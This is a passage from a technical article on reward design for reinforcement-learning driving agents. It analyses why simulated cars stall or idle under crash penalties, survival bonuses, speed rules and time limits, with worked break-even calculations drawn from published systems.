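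The study's two neural networks trained under the same reward, but the simpler one got blocked two to four times as often as the other across three sets of test routes. Gigaflow, the earlier system whose reward the study largely copied, had a blocking rate of zero on all three. Such large differences under nearly the same reward suggest that the blocking resulted from what the agents had learned and where they had trained, rather than from the reward.

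Driving agents can get stuck even when they are not trained on a reward. Zhang and colleagues show that CARLA's built-in Autopilot, which follows hand-written rules, gets blocked in dense traffic because it predicts danger too readily.

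## Stalling caused by crash penalties, and how to tell the causes apart

A car that earns nothing by standing still may stay parked anyway if it would lose more from crashes than it would earn by driving. By the earlier break-even condition, this happens when the progress reward per step is smaller than the chance of a crash per step multiplied by the crash penalty. Suppose progress earns 0.5 points per step and the crash penalty is 100 points. If the car crashes once in 1,000 steps, it loses an average of 0.1 points per step to crashes, so driving is better than staying parked, which earns zero. If it crashes once in 100 steps, the average loss rises to 1 point per step and staying parked is better.

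This *crash-penalty stalling* looks the same as idling for a survival bonus, but the two need different remedies, because removing a survival bonus can't fix stalling in a car that never received one.

### Crashing, idling and arriving

Knox and colleagues compare three drives to find how much risk of crashing a reward function makes worthwhile. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the second, it never leaves its parking place; and in the third, it arrives. They sum each drive's rewards without discounting, then calculate the probability of success at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked.

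One worked example from Knox and colleagues uses the reward in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017), where a simulated car is trained to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car gets 1 point for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Each attempt lasts at most 20 seconds, or 100 steps. Knox and colleagues assume a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

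| Drive | Step costs | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cross safely | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

If p is the chance of success, setting off earns 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) on average. This equals the parked car's −1 when 10.9p = 9.1, or p ≈ 0.835. Idling earns more if the car would make fewer than about five safe crossings for every crash.

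The parked car loses points, so this reward contains no survival bonus. Its step cost makes idling less attractive. Without the step cost, the three returns would be −10, 0 and 1, and the threshold would rise to 10/11, or about 91%.

The cars learned to cross despite the penalty. In four of the five scenarios Isele and colleagues tested, both trained networks succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. A car at a junction can wait for a gap, so it needs to set off only when its chance of success is high.

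The fifth scenario was a six-lane road with heavier traffic. A network that chose only when to set off crossed it in 98.46% of runs, while one that controlled its speed throughout crossed in 82.97%. The second network crashed in only 1.37% of runs and ran out of time in the other 15.66%, so its success rate is close to the 83% threshold only by coincidence.

Isele and colleagues found that many more runs timed out when objects hid oncoming traffic. The car had 60 seconds to turn left across two lanes, and the other cars never braked. With obstructions 90 metres long, the network that chose only when to set off crossed in 26.3% of runs, crashed in 27.9% and ran out of time in 45.8%.

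Under the same reward, this car would have earned a higher return by never moving. Standing still for 300 steps gives a return of −3, while the trained network averaged at best about −4.3, even if all its crashes came immediately and so incurred no step penalties.

Another network could also edge forward slowly before crossing. It crossed in 96.3% of runs and never ran out of time. Edging forward, which Isele and colleagues call creeping, made crossing less risky because it let the car see past the obstruction. A survival bonus, by contrast, encourages needlessly slow driving.

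The result fits stalling caused by crash penalties, since the car stopped waiting once it could reduce its risk. Poor learning must also have contributed, because the first network often set off when waiting would have earned more reward.

### An audit of nine published rewards

Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for nine driving rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Many of these rewards weighted speed or distance so heavily that a crash hardly mattered. The reward in the original CARLA paper, for instance, gave 1 point per metre. A car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route earned about 501 points, and a parked car earned none.

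Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crashed one: the junction reward and the reward from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among pedestrians. LeTS-Drive deducted 0.1 points per step and at least 500 points for a collision, with a larger deduction at higher speeds. Under this reward, setting off had a higher expected return than staying parked only if the chance of success was above about 96%. The appendix gives the return for a crash as −515.71, which would put the threshold at about 82%. But its formula gives about −2,342, which matches the 96%, so the printed return is probably a mistake.

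Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk teenager would still earn more by driving than by parking. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, driving earned more than parking once a car averaged about 1 km between collisions. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 times as far between collisions. They took the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied the risk by 37 for a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. The estimate leaves out unreported collisions, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards.

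The audit covers a small sample of early work, but at least one simulator still in use also scores crashing partway above staying parked. On a 200-unit route, MetaDrive's default reward gives about 95 points for driving halfway and then crashing, and zero for staying parked.

Rewards like these are unlikely to cause crash-penalty stalling, because their collision penalties are too small. Stalling becomes a risk when a designer raises those penalties to correct the rewards. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to require a policy to drive as safely as a drunk teenager.

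### Heavier penalties and learners that never move

The main objection to realistic crash penalties is that they can trap a learner in the local optimum of not moving. A beginner facing a penalty of 180,000 points would have no reason to start driving.

Under the junction reward, the acceptable collision penalty rises quickly with the driver's skill. If a driver makes n safe crossings for each crash, setting off beats waiting when the penalty is below 0.9 + 1.8n.

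| Chance of a safe crossing | Largest penalty at which setting off beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 179 |
| 99.9% | 1,799 |

Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward is part of the task and should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They say designers can start from a better policy or raise the collision weight as the agent improves. The lighter early penalty is a temporary training aid, and once the weight reaches its true value, the best policies are again the ones that are best under the true reward.

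Raising the weight gradually does not guarantee that the agent will find one of those policies. If the penalty rises faster than the agent's skill, the agent may stop moving partway through training. In the table, a driver who succeeds half the time would stall once the penalty passed 2.7 points.

Some recent systems raise their penalties during training. *MILER* (2026), which trains driving agents in simulation for use on real vehicles, starts with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, then increases them steadily over the first 2% of training. The stated purpose is to encourage exploration and keep the agent from settling on standing still, which may look like the safest policy. Because the schedule depends on the amount of training, a slow learner would face the full penalties at the same point as a fast one.

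*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also reduces the progress reward as it raises the penalties. It multiplies the progress reward by 1 − ρ and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by 1 + (λ − 1)ρ, where ρ goes from 0 to 1 during training and λ is greater than 1. If λ were 3, the progress reward would have halved and the penalties doubled when ρ reached 0.5. Leaving aside the reward for arriving, the highest crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile would then be a quarter of what it was at the start. By the end, the progress reward is zero, so the arrival reward has to provide most of the incentive to drive.

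*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) changes its reward in five stages. As routes get longer, the emphasis shifts from progress to route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. Saleem and Kim note that an earlier system, CuRLA, adds its collision penalty partway through training and otherwise keeps its reward fixed. Their own agent reached its goal in all 20 test drives on the longest routes, but in 55% of drives when they removed both the reward schedule and the gradual increase in difficulty. The comparison doesn't show how much the order of the safety terms contributed, because the schedule changes several rewards at once. It also doesn't show whether the unsuccessful cars had stalled.

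### Four tests for a stalled car

At a discount factor of 0.99, as shown earlier, a survival bonus of 1 point per step favours parking exactly as much as a crash penalty of 99 points. With either one, a driver who crashes once in 100 steps needs a progress reward of 0.99 per step to do as well by driving as by parking.

The break-even formula gives four ways to tell the causes apart. The table shows the progress reward per step at which driving breaks even with parking after each change.

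| Change | Bonus of 1, no crash penalty | No bonus, crash penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The car drives on after a crash | 0 | 0.99 |
| Subtract the parked car's reward from every step | 0 | 0.99 |
| Raise the discount factor to 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.99 |
| Remove all crash risk | 0, but the car still delays arriving unless arrival earns at least 99 points | 0, and any reward for arriving makes it arrive promptly |

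**Letting the car drive on after a crash** preserves its future bonuses, so idling for a bonus should disappear. Stalling caused by crash penalties remains and may get worse, because the car can now crash repeatedly. If progress earns 0.5 per step in the right-hand column, driving is worth about −25 points when the first crash ends the episode and −49 when the car drives on, while parking is worth zero in both cases.

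*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* warns of freezing, which fits this pattern. Cars in that set-up keep driving after a collision and receive no survival bonus, so a bonus cannot explain the freezing.

The designer can subtract the reward a parked car receives, but has to measure it first. This takes no training, because a script can hold the car still while the simulator records the reward. The measurement should come from the place where the trained car stalls, since a reward such as Roach's gives a stationary car nothing on a clear road but a full point at a red light.

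Subtracting too much gives a misleading result. In the right-hand column, subtracting 1 point from every step would penalize each step, which would also get the car moving. The designer might then conclude that the car had been idling to collect a bonus, even though there was none.

**Raising the discount factor** increases the total value of future bonuses but leaves the expected loss from the next crash unchanged. In the junction task, it even makes stalling less likely, because the reward for arriving comes later than the penalty for crashing. With the same three drives as before, the required chance of success falls from about 96% at a discount factor of 0.9 to 87% at 0.99 and 83% with no discounting.

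The test should count only cars that stand still and exclude those that just slow down. A higher discount factor makes any car with a positive progress reward more careful, because a crash would lose it more future progress. *MILER* notes that its agent has unlimited time to collect rewards and that this discourages risky driving.

One test is to remove the crash risk by putting the car on an empty road where it can't collide with anything, so the crash penalty has no effect. If the car drives well there but waits near its goal, it is waiting to keep collecting a per-step reward that would end on arrival. This test works only if the car has learned to drive, so a designer may have to train it on the empty road first.

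The first three tests need a fresh training run, with several random seeds, because a stalled policy may be a local optimum and could stay stalled under the new settings even after the original cause is removed. The tests also need some reward for moving. If the only reward term is a collision penalty, as in the *DriveMind* comparison, the car has no reason to drive, whatever the discount factor or the way episodes end.

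### When both causes act together

Many reward functions combine a crash penalty with a term that a parked car can collect. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* counts collision penalties among the most common reward terms in CARLA research. It cites one study for the small bonus for collision-free steps and lists the same study among those with a collision term.

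The effects of the survival bonus and the crash penalty add up. Suppose the survival bonus is 0.1 per step, the crash penalty is 10, the discount factor is 0.99 and the car crashes once in 100 steps. The bonus adds an implied penalty of 9.9, so the total penalty for a crash is 19.9. Driving must then earn a progress reward of 0.199 per step to match parking. If the progress reward is 0.15, the car stays parked. Removing either the bonus or the penalty would make driving the better choice, so the car stalls only because both are present.

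The two causes of stalling can combine strongly. If the junction reward gave the car 0.01 per step instead of subtracting it, parking would earn 1 point, a safe crossing 1.2 and a crash −9.9. The chance of success needed to make crossing worthwhile would rise from about 83% to 98%. With the 60-second limit, parking would earn 3 points, more than a safe crossing, so the car would have no reason to cross.

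Removing one cause of stalling is not always enough. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) trained simulated drivers with a base reward of 2, minus penalties. After a collision, the car that should have given way received a large penalty and the simulation restarted. Speeds from zero up to the car's maximum carried no penalty, so a stationary car could keep the full base reward.

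According to the paper, the policy would brake to a standstill to avoid collisions if left like this. The break-even formula gives the same answer, since moving earned nothing extra. The collision penalty would favour parking even without the base reward, and so would the base reward alone, because a crash forfeits future base rewards. The researchers instead required a minimum speed, low enough for the car to stop safely with gentle braking, which let it slow down for stop lines and other vehicles.

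### Cars that stop for other reasons

A test that counts every stop as idling would penalize a car for waiting at a red light, so designers need a way to recognize lawful stops. Saleem and Kim penalize a car for standing still for more than a second or two, unless it stops within 20 metres of a red light. With one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the episode ended when the car stopped, unless it was behind an obstacle or at a red light.

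These exemptions can create a bonus for standing still. In Saleem and Kim's reward, a car well aligned with its route earns points for its position even when stationary, and more for stopping correctly at a red light. Without the idling penalty, it could collect those points for as long as the light stays red, much as the Roach agents did. How much this matters depends on the size of the other rewards.

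A car that follows a fixed rule, with no learning, can also be too cautious. Isele and colleagues compared their networks with a common rule that lets a car cross only when it estimates that approaching vehicles will take long enough to arrive. They set this time as low as they could without causing a collision. On the busy six-lane road, the car following the rule crossed in 39.2% of runs and ran out of time in the rest.

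A *standoff* occurs when two cars each wait for the other to move. The cars from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* got blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios, either in standoffs with oncoming vehicles or because they stopped in tight, probably unfamiliar turns. Waiting is reasonable if the other driver will eventually move, but in these standoffs the wait could last until the test ended.

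The crash penalty may have made both problems worse. The network received each car's collision weight as an input, and the tests set that weight to its maximum, so the cars drove as if collisions carried the largest penalty used in training.

With this design, the researchers could lower the collision weight at test time, without retraining, and see whether the stuck cars started to move. If they did, excessive caution about crashes would be a likely cause; if not, unfamiliar roads or poor handling of other drivers would be more likely. Keeping the weight at 0.5 or above would make the comparison cleaner, because below that value a collision with another vehicle did not end the car's episode in training.

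### The inertia problem

Cars trained by imitation, without any reward, can also stop and fail to restart. In *behaviour cloning*, a neural network learns from recordings to copy an expert's steering, throttle and braking. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in this method. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, usually because it is at a red light or in traffic, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the car has stopped, this association can keep it stopped even after the light turns green.

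Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stayed still without trying to accelerate for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. More recordings of the same kind of driving also contain more examples of stationary cars staying stationary.

They tried to reduce the problem by training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to use visual cues, such as a clear road or a green light, and rely less on the speed reading. The table shows the share of successful drives in an unfamiliar town and weather.

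| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

Collisions and other failures also lower these success rates, so they don't measure inertia alone. Codevilla and colleagues still saw some cars fail to restart after the change.

The random seed also affected how readily a car stopped. When two networks that differed only in their seed drove in dense traffic, one crashed more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop even when it was in no danger.

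*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tries to identify which inputs cause the expert's actions and trains the driving policy on those. It reports over 75% fewer inertia problems and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods in CARLA. The paper argues that researchers should measure both together, because making a car speed up may fix inertia but cause collisions.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which a car stops and stays stopped whenever its speed is close to zero. A researcher could also test for this by giving a stopped car's network a false speed reading, as if the car were moving. If the car then pulls away, the true speed reading was probably keeping it stopped.

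The check would also help with systems that learn from recordings of human drivers before they use reinforcement learning. A car that stands still after such training may have learned to do so from the recordings, before it received any reward.

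## Progress requirements

A designer who finds a car idling can change the reward for standing still or remove the option. Both changes affect the break-even condition, under which parking yields more reward than driving when g < h(C + db/(1 − d)), where g is the progress reward per step, h the chance of a crash per step, C the crash penalty, b the survival bonus and d the discount factor. Rewarding only progress sets b to zero. A penalty for standing still makes the parked car's reward negative, and a minimum speed rules out parking, so the comparison no longer applies.

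Without a progress requirement, a car may drive only because of something other than its reward. Jaeger and colleagues cite an earlier system by Lu and colleagues, whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Never moving would be the best policy under that reward if traffic reacted to the car. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the system learned to drive because it also trained by imitation and because its replayed traffic would hit a stationary car.

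### Paying only for the route completed

Jaeger and colleagues' own reward has a single source of points, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

reward = route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − end penalty.

The soft penalty factors, which lie between 0 and 1, cover rules that a car may have to break to avoid something worse. One factor is 0 when the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. Another falls from 1 to 0 as the car drifts from the centre of its lane to the lane marking, and a third does the same as its speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. If a one-second forecast predicts a collision, the car earns half its usual points for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Uncomfortable driving can halve the points again.

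The episode ends if the car collides with something, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stays at or below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. The end penalty is 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero for the other violations.

A whole route is worth 100 points, however long the car takes. A stationary car earns nothing on a clear road or at a red light, so an agent can't collect reward by sitting through red phases, as some did under the Roach reward. Waiting only postpones the points, so Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to discourage delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a ten-second delay cuts the value of the remaining route by 63%.

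As a small exception, a car with a 50-second penalty could benefit from waiting for it to expire and then completing the rest of its route at full value. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worthwhile only if the penalty has fewer than 69 steps left and the car is also fewer than 69 steps from the end. The policy would struggle to exploit this, because only the network that estimates future reward during training receives the remaining penalty time as an input.

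The end penalty has to be small so that an untrained agent doesn't lose points by driving. The training routes are 1 km long, so each metre is worth 0.1 points. With an end penalty of 1, driving earns more than parking if the car covers more than 10 metres between crashes. A penalty of 10 would raise this threshold to 100 metres, and a penalty of 100 would raise it to the whole kilometre. The car's speed doesn't affect these distances because the reward depends on distance travelled.

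Soft penalties increase the distance a beginner must drive between crashes. A car that breaks every comfort limit and keeps triggering the collision forecast earns a quarter of its points, so it must cover 40 metres between crashes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore advise keeping a factor above zero if a beginner can't avoid triggering it; otherwise, the beginner would earn nothing by driving.

A small end penalty can also lead an agent to risk a crash rather than wait. At 5 m/s, a car earns 0.05 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a long clear road ahead is worth about 5 points. If the car waits ten seconds for a gap, that value falls to 1.8. If it goes at once and crashes with probability p, its expected value is 5 − 6p, so going is better than waiting if the crash risk is below 53%. If going at once also incurs a forecast penalty that halves the car's points for 50 seconds,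 the highest risk worth taking falls to about 20%, which is still far above what a human driver would accept.

The trained agent did better than this calculation might suggest. In Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA comparison, it hit other vehicles less often than the other learned planners, but twice as often as PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules.

That agent trained for a week on one server with eight graphics processors, covering 300 million steps, or close to a year of simulated driving. It had a driving score of 64 and completed 82% of its routes on average, compared with 31 and 63% for a similar agent trained on 10 million steps. Its remaining failures were mostly missed motorway exits and collisions with cars that ran red lights, rather than idling.

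The published Roach settings scored 22 on the same routes, but with only 10 million steps of training, so the 42-point gap reflects more data as well as a different reward. At 10 million steps, the best scores for the two rewards in the mini-batch comparison were only four points apart, so the simpler reward's main advantage was that training could be scaled up without collapsing. Jaeger and colleagues caution that they tested the simpler reward only with PPO, which sums rewards over many steps. It may be harder to use with algorithms that learn from one step to the next, such as soft actor-critic, because it gives so little guidance along the way.

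### Charging for time and paying for motion

Many designers keep a speed reward and add a step cost. A cost of c at every step is a negative survival bonus, so driving earns more than parking when

g > h(C − dc/(1 − d)).

The moving car pays the cost as well, so the cost helps only by making the end of an episode less bad. A charge that applies only to a stationary car works twice, because the car also stops paying as soon as it moves:

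g + c > h(C − dc/(1 − d)).

The table shows the progress reward needed for driving to match parking when the crash penalty is 100, the car crashes once in 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Charge per step | Charged at every step | Charged only when stationary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts 0.1 at every step in CARLA, with the stated aim of keeping the car from standing still. The reward also gives 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, up to a desired speed of 8 m/s, and deducts 200 for a collision. The speed reward provides nearly all the incentive to move. If the discount factor were 0.99, the step penalty would reduce the effective collision penalty from 200 to about 190. Ignoring the smaller terms, a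 car at 8 m/s would then need 24 steps between crashes, instead of 25, to outscore a parked car.

*Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) used the same step penalty a year earlier to train a car to cross a busy roundabout. Knox and colleagues describe its purpose as making the car reach its goal quickly. A step penalty suits that purpose better, because the penalties stop when the car arrives, so any delay lowers its total reward. It can also make an early crash attractive, because standing still for the full 50 seconds loses 50 points under this reward, while a collision loses 10 and leaving the lane loses 1, and either ends the episode.

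Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) explain in *MicroRacer* that in CarRacing, a simple racing environment, a car gains a total of 1,000 points for visiting every tile of the track and loses 0.1 points per frame. Users consider the game solved when an agent consistently scores 900, which means completing the track within 1,000 frames. As in Jaeger and colleagues' reward, waiting earns nothing, but here the car also loses points while it waits.

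Rewarding motion itself is riskier than rewarding progress. Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small car-like robot to manoeuvre out of tight dead ends. To discourage freezing, they rewarded its speed and turning rate at each step, regardless of direction. They also rewarded speed towards the exit and gave 500 points for reaching the target.

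A robot could collect the motion reward by rocking back and forth with its wheels turned. At the highest speed and steering angle that the formulas allow, this would earn about 4.6 points per step, or roughly 2,300 over a 500-step episode. The rewards for moving towards and away from the exit would cancel out. Discounting prevents this from being the best policy. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Xiong and Chen used, endless rocking is worth about 454 points, just below the 500 for arriving, but at 0.995 it would be worth about 910. The failures they describe have a different cause. In very tight or irregular dead ends, the robot may commit too early to a bad turn.

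### Speed floors and endings for slow cars

A minimum speed makes parking impossible. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) keep a simulated car's speed between 1 and 5 m/s, explaining that standing still would otherwise be an excellent way to avoid collisions. The car's reward at each step equals its speed. It loses 100 points for hitting an obstacle, after which the simulator moves it to a safe place and it continues.

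A car can meet the speed floor without making progress. Bignold and colleagues call driving in a circle the most natural way to avoid obstacles while maintaining speed. Each turning action changes the car's direction by 5 degrees at any speed, so the tightest circle takes 72 steps and its radius is proportional to speed. They chose a map where the car can complete an unobstructed circle only at low speed.

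A car circling at 1 m/s earns 1 point per step with no risk. Driving at 5 m/s earns more if the car hits something less often than about once every 25 steps. In effect, the speed floor replaces parking, which earns nothing, with circling, which earns a fifth of the maximum. A reward for progress along a route would give the circling car nothing.

Other designers let the car stop but end the episode when it does. In MicroRacer, a racing environment for teaching, the reward is the car's speed, and the car receives a negative reward if it goes too slowly or leaves the track. Suppose a designer gives both failures the same penalty and ends the episode as soon as the car stops. Driving is then always better than parking, because a parked car is certain to get the penalty and a moving car gets it only if it leaves the track.

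A delay before the rule takes effect weakens it considerably, because the agent discounts distant penalties. The next table uses a penalty of 100 for both failures, one crash in 100 steps, ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Time a car may stand still before the episode ends | Progress reward needed for driving to match parking |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 seconds | none |
| 10 seconds | 0.27 |
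| 30 seconds | 0.90 |
| 90 seconds | 1.00 |

As under the Roach reward, a 90-second rule adds almost no incentive to drive, but it saves training time by restarting stuck cars. Jaeger and colleagues' reward also has no penalty for triggering the rule. Ending an episode for low speed no longer discourages idling if the learner treats the ending as a truncation and credits the car with future reward. Jaeger and colleagues did this in their version of Think2Drive, another CARLA agent, when the car had not exceeded 0.1 m/s for 100 seconds.

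*Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* penalizes a car 10 points for stopping, the same as for a collision. A car that creeps along in the middle of its lane avoids this penalty and gets the full reward for lane position, though none for speed. If the two rewards had equal weights, the creeping car would get half as much reward per step as a car at the target speed of 15 m/s.

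A stall penalty lowers a slow car's reward without ending the episode. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) applies one when a tenth-scale racing car stays below 0.05 m/s "for a duration", and also rewards the car for each waypoint it passes. The paper gives neither the duration nor the size of the penalty, so readers cannot calculate the break-even point. The agent only chooses how far ahead the steering controller aims, and a separate controller sets the speed, so the penalty probably applies mostly to cars that get stuck rather than to cars whose policy has learned to wait.

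Any minimum speed threshold encourages the agent to drive just above it. A car moving at 0.11 m/s never breaks a 0.1 m/s rule but takes about two and a half hours to cover a kilometre. Raising the threshold to a normal driving speed would stop the crawling, but cars with good reason to be slow would then break the rule too.

### Red lights, queues and pedestrians

Racing tracks and obstacle courses have no lawful stops, so a rule that works well there can fail on a street. The CARLA tests in *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) end an episode when the car is too slow for too long. This rule can also fail on a street with traffic, because the test scenes contain no other traffic and the car never has to wait in a queue. The table applies the rules described above to four street situations.

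| Rule | Red light for 30 seconds | Pedestrian on a crossing | Queue for two minutes | Creeping just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed floor of 1 m/s | Car rolls 30 metres | Car cannot stop | Car cannot stop | Allowed |
| Any stop counts as an accident | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Allowed |
| Stall penalty after 10 seconds | Penalty | No penalty if the wait is short | Penalty | Allowed |
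| Episode ends after 90 seconds | No effect | No effect | Episode ends | Allowed |

The motorway rule is especially awkward in a traffic jam, because a car that stops behind stationary traffic loses the same 10 points as one that drives into it. In the study, the two slow vehicles that box the car in keep a constant speed, so the car can follow them without stopping.

A car that must always keep a minimum speed can never obey stop signs under Jaeger and colleagues' rules, which require it to slow to 0 m/s before it crosses one.

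Designers usually add exemptions to progress requirements. In CARLA, they commonly set a target speed that falls when the car should stop. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) rewards the car for matching a desired speed, 40 km/h unless the situation calls for another. Jaeger and colleagues say this general design became dominant among CARLA's leading reinforcement-learning agents. Roach's reward is one version of it, and some agents trained with that reward learned to wait at green lights.

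An exemption that suspends a penalty for standing still is much safer than one that gives a reward. Suppose a stationary car receives a penalty of c per step, except at a red light, and the light is green for 100 steps and red for 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that never moves again after the start of a green phase faces a total discounted penalty of 65c, compared with 100c without the exemption. The exemption therefore reduces the incentive to set off by about a third, but the car still can't gain reward by staying.

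Queues are harder to exempt from the penalty because a stationary vehicle ahead may be either waiting or parked. If the car is never penalized behind a stopped vehicle, it can pull up behind a parked van and stay there. A time limit on the exemption would prevent this, but a real queue can last longer than the limit, and the car is then penalized for waiting correctly.

At a pedestrian crossing, the rule has to distinguish people about to cross from people standing nearby. Otherwise, it can penalize the car for correctly stopping for someone about to step out, or let the car wait without penalty for as long as anyone remains on the pavement.

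A route-completion reward avoids most of these judgements because the designer only has to define violations, not lawful stops. Suppose a car faces 30 more seconds of red, with a clear road beyond the light worth 5 points. Waiting reduces that value to about 0.25, but running the light incurs a 1-point penalty and ends the episode, so waiting is still better. The same reasoning applies to queues and pedestrians, because a collision also ends the episode.

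The remaining difficulty is the 90-second ending, which can cut a car's route short only because the car is stuck in a long queue. Jaeger and colleagues dropped this ending in nuPlan because they found it hard to choose a suitable threshold for scenes that last only 15 seconds.

### How benchmarks score progress

Idling can show up in a benchmark score even if it did not in the training reward. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for infractions, so a car that never leaves the start scores zero even if it breaks no rules.

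The nuPlan score starts from the same weighted average that Jaeger and colleagues tried as a training reward. A stationary car on a clear road can get 69 out of 100 on this average. The benchmark then applies several multipliers. One depends on whether the car is making progress, and if it is zero, the total score is zero. The others cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction.

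A slow car that passes nuPlan's progress test still scores well. If it gets half marks for route completion and full marks for everything else, its score is 84. In CARLA, completing half a route without any infraction gives a driving score of 50.

Progress scores also depend on how other vehicles behave. PlanTF, a planner that learned from recorded human driving, scored 98.8 on nuPlan's progress test when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, but 89.5 when they reacted to its car. Jaeger and colleagues note that reactive vehicles regularly block the road in this simulator, so blocked roads may cause part of such a drop. Their own planner scored above 99 in both kinds of traffic, which suggests that blocked roads alone don't explain PlanTF's result.

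CARLA's benchmark also records minimum-speed infractions, which can reveal a car that finishes its route by driving slowly. PDM-Lite averaged 12.5 km/h, compared with 16.4 km/h for Jaeger and colleagues' agent, and had about 4.5 times as many of these infractions. PDM-Lite still had the higher driving score, 73 to 64, because it completed every route and hit half as many vehicles.

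## Time limits and what happens when they expire

Most driving simulators stop an episode after a set number of steps, even if the car has gone nowhere. The limit caps the survival bonus that a parked car can collect. How much the cap matters depends on the discount factor and on how the learning algorithm treats a timeout.

### What idling is worth under a limit

Suppose the survival bonus is b per step, the discount factor is d and the limit is T steps. If nothing counts after the limit, the earlier formula for a constant reward over T steps gives the value of parking as

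b(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d).

With b = 1 and d = 0.99, a limit of 100 steps lowers this value from 100 points to 63.4, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366.

The time limit also cuts short a driving car's episodes. The last column of the table shows the progress reward per step at which driving and parking give the same return, for a car that crashes once in 100 steps and receives no separate crash penalty.

| Limit (steps) | Value of parking | Break-even progress reward |
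|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.99 |
| None | 100 | 0.99 |

A limit of 100 steps halves the progress reward needed to make driving better than parking, but doesn't eliminate the need for one. A reward of 0.3 points of progress per step is still too small, since driving is then worth 56.6 and parking 63.4. With no progress reward, a moving car collects the same survival bonus per step as a parked one but sometimes crashes and loses the remaining bonuses, so no time limit can make driving the better choice.

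Limits in published work are usually too long to have even this effect. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* gives 800, 1,000 and 3,000 steps as examples from CARLA research. At a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 800 steps lowers the value of parking by 0.03 points. A limit of 100 steps would lower it much more, but at ten steps per second the car would have only ten seconds to finish its route.

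### Termination or truncation

The figure of 63.4 holds only if the learner treats the time limit as a termination. Many learners use *bootstrapping*, which estimates the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value they currently expect from the next state. If the limit counts as a termination, no future value is added to the last step, so that step is worth 1 point. The step before it is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, the one before that 2.97, and the first of the 100 steps 63.4.

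Under truncation, the learner adds the estimated value of the state in which the clock stopped. For a parked car, that is the same parking place it started from. Suppose the learner begins with an estimate of zero and updates it after each episode:

- After one episode, the estimate is 63.4.
- In the next, the learner credits the car with those 63.4 points at the limit. Discounted over 100 steps they are worth 23.2, which raises the estimate to 86.6.
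- The following two episodes raise it to 95.1 and 98.2.

The estimate approaches 100, the value of idling with no limit at all. A shorter limit would only slow the approach.

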